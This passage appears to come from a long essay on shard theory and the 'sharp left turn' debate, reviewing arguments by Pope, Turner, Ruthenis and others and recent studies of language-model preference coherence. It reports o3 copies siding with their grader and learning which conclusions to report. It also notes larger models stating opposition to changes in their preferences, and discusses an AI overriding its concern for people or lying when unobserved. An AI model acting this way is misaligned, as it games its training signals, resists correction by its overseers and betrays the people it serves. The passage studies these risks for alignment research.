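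A commenter under Soares's post took this further, arguing that reflection would mostly extend the one or few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, rather than average all of them. Shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because they are closely connected to planning. The commenter feels an urge to eat ice cream when they see it, but doesn't consider eating it morally valuable and so plans around the urge. An AI might treat many of its safety habits the same way. It would then keep some of its original values but lose the ones its developers cared about most.

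Another commenter suggested treating self-reflection as a context like any other. Developers could put the AI in situations where it thinks about its values and reward it for reaching the right conclusions. This is the obvious remedy if shard theory is correct, but the o3 results are a reason for caution, because a model that pays attention to its grader might learn which conclusions to report.

### The sweets aisle

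On AXRP, Pope discussed people who keep Oreos out of sight because they know they will eat them otherwise. He argued that someone with a fixed value for Oreos and a fixed value for fitness would weigh one against the other and gain nothing by hiding the Oreos. Hiding them makes sense if the sight of an Oreo activates a shard that is inactive at other times. The shards that are active when a person plans her day can then keep that shard inactive by controlling what she sees.

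This is evidence for context-dependent values, but it also describes how some of them could lose power. The fifth of nine theses in Chan's summary of shard theory is that shards that plan and pursue goals across many situations will gradually take control. If a health-shard keeps someone out of the candy store, the candy-shard never fires and so isn't reinforced, while the health-shard gets stronger.

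Chan sketched a simple model of this. Each shard has a score, and the probability that it determines the agent's action is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Two shards with equal scores each determine the action half the time. If the planning shard's score then rises, the other shard loses influence even though its own score hasn't changed. Its share of decisions falls to 27% when the gap between the scores is 1, about 5% when it is 3, and below 1% when it is 5.

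Chan himself doubts the details, because he thinks that an agent's shards would become more goal-directed overall but that this could happen through merging and reconciliation as easily as through a seizure of power. Avoiding the situations that activate a shard also helps preserve it, since training changes a shard mainly when it is active. A shard that never fires may survive almost unaltered, unless the training method prunes unused parts of the network. The shopper who gets lost in the supermarket and ends up among the sweets may find her craving intact. An AI whose users choose its tasks has even less control than she does over the situations it encounters.

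### One goal compiled from many

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, expects reflection to produce more than a bargain. His example is a camper who hears crunching in a forest at night and is suddenly alert without knowing why. If an animal then attacks, she can see that the reaction was useful and turn it into a rule. She can then ask what the rule is for and conclude that it protects her from ambush. Once she knows this, she can also watch for other signs of one, such as strange smells and moving grass.

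Ruthenis thinks the process repeats. Avoiding ambushes, fleeing fights she can't win and living where there is plenty of prey all suggest a broader goal, avoiding death. Combined with goals such as making her loved ones happy, this might become a concern for human prosperity in general. He thinks a capable AI would continue until it had compiled its contextual goals into one. He expects training to encourage this, since an explicit goal still works in unfamiliar places where old reflexes fail. Some goals won't merge neatly, so an AI that wanted both diamonds and ice cream would end up with a weighted sum of the two.

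So far this resembles Turner's ending, except that in Ruthenis's account the agent treats its shards as clues to its purpose and can overrule them. If the camper is certain that her forest has no predators, she ignores her fear of the noise. An AI might similarly conclude that its concern for people was a rough guide to some larger goal, and override that concern whenever the two conflicted.

Turner asked why the planner should control this process, when general-purpose shards could be directing the planner. If they are, the concern for people encoded in those shards would count against a compiled goal that sacrificed them. People seem to side with their reasoning in some cases and their feelings in others. They dismiss a fear once they know it is groundless, but many also distrust a clever argument for doing something they find monstrous. Neither researcher has shown which tendency would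 dominate in an AI.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained that shard theorists were so keen to rebut the picture of a rational utility maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner pointed to the diamond story and his exchange with Dai. He also said that he had burned out before getting past introductory material, and that checking whether real systems develop situational shards at all had seemed more important, which led to the maze experiments.

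In an online discussion titled *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a contributor noted that the theory does not rule out a system that grows more coherent and effectively maximises whichever goals win a complicated competition. A reader of the diamond story made a related complaint, that it begins with reflexes such as "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it" and ends with shards that negotiate, with little explanation of how such reflexes could turn into such shards. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial.

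## Whether greater capability would unify or replace learned values

An AI could also lose its values without thinking about them. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a sudden spread of abilities to new domains that breaks an AI's alignment. If he is right, developers may learn little about a stronger AI's values by studying those of a weaker one.

The usual evidence for this is human history. Natural selection shaped people by favouring whatever helped their genes to spread. Human abilities then grew enormously within a few tens of thousands of years, too fast for selection to keep up, and people used them to pursue goals of their own, for example by inventing contraception. In this analogy, selection stands for AI training and the human brain for the mind that training builds.

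### What evolution threw away

Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), which won first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He begins by noting that an animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning disappears when it dies. It passes on only its genes, which selection changes a little in each generation. Humans got around this bottleneck when culture began to pass on part of what each generation had learned.

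Pope estimates how much difference this made:

- At two updates a second for 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation.
- Genetic evolution makes one update in the same time.
- If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates' worth. Culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

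The estimate counts a brain update as equal to a step of evolution, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. The conclusion would also hold if the fraction passed on were much smaller, since culture would still be over 1,000 times faster at one part in a million.

On this account, human abilities rose sharply because brains already learned quickly and what they learned began to accumulate. AI developers have no similar untapped source of gains, because they already put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result. To repeat what went wrong in evolution, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective doesn't refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop than in its outer one. Later researchers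 removed nearly all of the inner loop's computing and got about the same performance.

Training each new model from scratch wastes less than it appears to, because each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last. Even perfect reuse of the old computing would add comparatively little.

Pope separately answers the point about contraception by arguing that ancestral and modern humans are different "training runs". A modern city-dweller's brain learned its values from scratch in modern surroundings, not among foragers. The differences between ancestral and modern humans therefore don't show what happens when one trained system meets a new environment. Another writer doubts that human goals changed so much. People still want sex and still want to have and protect children, all of which selection favoured, and foragers kept their families small long before modern contraception.

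If Pope is right, the sharp left turn loses its main historical support. That removes an argument that learned values will break, but they could still break for reasons unrelated to evolution. Pope accepted this in a later exchange, saying that a fast rise in capability might lead to misalignment through some other cause.

### Whether the human leap is evidence at all

That exchange was with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. He imagined a different history, in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argued that anyone who saw that would surely worry less about AI, so actual history must be some reason for worry.

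Pope replied that such a world was close to impossible, because evolution's waste of learning made a human leap almost certain whether or not minds generally tend to leap ahead of the processes that build them. An event that was almost certain either way is no evidence for the tendency. Someone who gave the tendency a 20% chance (an invented number) before learning of the human leap should still give it about 20% afterward.

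| Chance of a human leap without the tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the leap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

The table assumes that the leap was certain if the tendency exists. Mowshowitz doubted that the leap was so heavily determined, but agreed that if it was, people should discuss its causes instead of citing evolution. The dispute therefore depends on whether Pope has explained the leap correctly.

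Another critic argued that nobody understands the origins of culture well enough to say. Many animals pass on more than genes, through parental teaching, imitation, hormones and structures such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in certain areas of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which should help it copy its parents. If animals already had ways to pass on learning, it would be odd for such a large advantage to go unused until humans. Perhaps the crucial event was that a particular idea or practice began to spread from brain to brain, starting a second kind of evolution. In that case a small discovery could set off a sudden leap, and something similar might happen with AI.

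A commenter defended Pope by pointing out that these channels are far weaker than speech. A beaver's offspring may inherit a dam, but not a better understanding of how dams work. This is a good reason to think accumulation mattered, though it doesn't explain what started it.

The critic also questioned whether AI lacks a bottleneck. Someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, open a fresh chat and find that the model hadn't retained it. This is a serious problem for Pope's claim that AI has no large untapped reserve of learning. A model may work out useful things in millions of conversations that never reach its weights, and an efficient way to keep them would let that learning accumulate.

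### Takeoff when AIs do the research

Pope allowed for a fast rise in capability and described two ways it could happen. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. They could also seek out training data that teaches them new skills, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, to be easier to manage through experiments, and to produce less general abilities. He also expected alignment methods to mostly keep working through it.

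He based that last prediction on the record of human research. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings. A new architecture might stop the existing settings for training on human feedback from working well, but he thought ordinary engineering could fix this. He had not run experiments on the pairings, and he urged researchers to test them. He was more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, because models get their values largely from data, and repeated training on their own outputs could shift those values in strange directions.

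AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the first of these processes has begun. Pope expected that it might, so this doesn't refute him. But more now depends on the word "ordinary", since engineering repairs take time. If AIs produce advances faster than people can check them, alignment methods will keep up only if AIs also speed up the repairs. AIs that do research can also choose and write training data, which introduces the danger Pope thought greater.

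Mowshowitz had raised a version of this worry in 2023. Many copies of a human-level researcher, working at an AI's speed, might accelerate progress by orders of magnitude, which seemed to him "a sharp enough left turn". Pope answered that a sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail. Mowshowitz expects it to fail, because he thinks a large enough increase in capability breaks every known alignment method. They also disagree about speed. Pope expected neither of his two routes to suddenly accelerate progress by several orders of magnitude, but a tenfold acceleration, which would compress ten years of research into one, would still fit his prediction.

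Values can also shift without a sudden leap. Copies of o3 increasingly sided with their grader over an ordinary training run, and this didn't require an inner learner to escape its training.

### Whether staying good is simple to learn

On AXRP, Pope gave a reason to expect good values to last. Neural networks tend to learn "low-frequency" functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. He thinks the desire to remain good is one of these functions. What counts as good depends on the details of each case, but "don't go insane and murder everyone" applies almost everywhere. An AI that had learned this desire would not need an exact copy of human values, because it would try to stay good as it changed.

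He argues similarly that always being honest is a simpler policy than lying whenever people won't notice. A liar has to track small clues about what each person is likely to catch, so its behaviour changes with tiny differences in the situation.

Filan was not persuaded. He argued that people make mistakes when they rate an AI's behaviour, so a model might learn to do whatever earns a high rating, which is also a simple policy. Honesty could then seem more complicated, since an honest model has to detect when the ratings are wrong and act against them. Pope agreed that training pushes a model towards highly rated behaviour but replied, much as Turner does about reward, that ratings shape a model's habits of thought without becoming its goal. Filan said he didn't know why Pope expected that. The o3 experiments have since strengthened Filan's argument.

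Pope also claimed that alignment generalises further than capability. For example, nobody knows which proteins to build first to make molecular nanotechnology, but everyone knows that the finished machines shouldn't take people apart. Filan answered that some skills, such as learning efficiently from new data, are general as well. The nanotechnology example is also about knowing what is right, and a hostile AI could know what is right without caring about it.

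Pope noted that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people despite very different sensory input, which he took as further evidence that good values are fairly easy to learn. But he conceded that shard theory alone can't rule out evil minds, because some humans are evil and the theory has to be true of them too. He concluded from the theory only that this kind of learning can produce real values. The rest of his optimism came from evidence about deep learning and about how reliably people acquire their values.

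The argument from simple functions is also hard to reconcile with the rest of shard theory. If networks tend to learn functions that vary little, they should also tend to learn values that apply everywhere rather than values that switch on and off. Pope would presumably answer that useful work requires variety. He described a language model that its developers had trained too hard to be positive, so that it turned every conversation to a wedding party. He called such a model useless, and predicted that AI systems will not pursue the same thing in every context. Filan pointed out that steering every topic to weddings takes some flexibility. A fixed goal can produce very different behaviour from one conversation to the next.

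### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models grow more consistent as they improve. Their results bear on shard theory only if the measurements distinguish random inconsistency from preferences that depend on the setting. For example, one model might choose between A and B with equal probability in every setting, while another picks A 95% of the time when writing news and B 95% of the time when writing fiction. Averaged over both settings, each picks A half the time, but only the second has the stable, context-dependent values that shard theory predicts.

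The best-known evidence for growing coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treated as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model's chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

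P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the standardised gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one standard unit gives 84%. The better these utilities predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, like the diner's over pizza, in under 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. In open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences, as one would expect from Turner's diamond story. However, the researchers measured this opposition by the models' stated choices, not by whether they tried to resist retraining.

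Scale seems to have strengthened one familiar source of inconsistency, even as preference cycles became rarer. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. Hyperbolic discounting fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, while a constant discount rate fit them worse. Hyperbolic discounting is the standard explanation for reversals like the voucher-holder's.

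Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices proves little. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they wrote seven versions of 100 of the outcomes, each better than the last, and compared every version with 30 other statements. This gave 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

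| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not simply rise with scale. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole curve. Seven different scores in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even the weakest result shows considerable order. Models gave more consistent answers when they reasoned first, which mildly supports the argument from reflection, although answering more consistently is far short of a model rewriting its values.

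Models' choices between descriptions of tasks may also differ from how they act. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. By contrast, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reported a gap between models' measured utilities and their behaviour. Earlier work it discusses found that preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

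### Random failures and changes of setting

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

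The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, among others. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The finding is consistent with the ladder results, because giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for most of them. The erratic attempts were those in which a model happened to reason longer than usual.

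Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their errors tended to be more erratic, though that trend was noisy. Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its behaviour is less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, 80% of it variance. Variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, but its share rises because bias falls faster, from 0.20 to 0.02.

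These results count against the idea that more capable models are already turning into single-minded optimisers, but they offer shard theory little direct support. This is because a model with firm but context-dependent values would answer each question the same way every time, and so would score as highly consistent. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets and, they believe, no serious flaw in what training rewarded. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that consistent error would dominate as models improve. The models they tested date from 2025, so the balance between consistent and inconsistent error may already have changed.

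The closest test of shard theory's prediction is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models the same choices in five settings: a plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a video blog. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the setting changed the models' choices far more than rewording the question or raising the randomness of their output did.

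In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the better "vibes". The researchers tested every pair of settings for each model and trait and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons, against about 5% expected by chance. All five models shifted towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script, and towards the Global North when answering the plain question.

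Another experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome held across settings, but the rates at which models traded outcomes against each other changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A shift of 2.47 would turn a ten-to-one rate into about four to one or 25 to one. A mind with several lasting values and no fixed exchange rate between them would behave in much the same way.

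But some of the variation cannot come from values, because answers about life expectancy and democracy, which the researchers classed as objective, also differed in 31% of comparisons. Even on matters of taste, a model might have one constant aim, such as pleasing its audience, and give different answers because it expects bloggers and teachers to want different things. To rule this out, researchers would need to change the setting without changing what the model believes its readers want.

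The more capable models in this group did not look more unified either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive, with 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and a model that writes better may simply be better at adapting to its readers.
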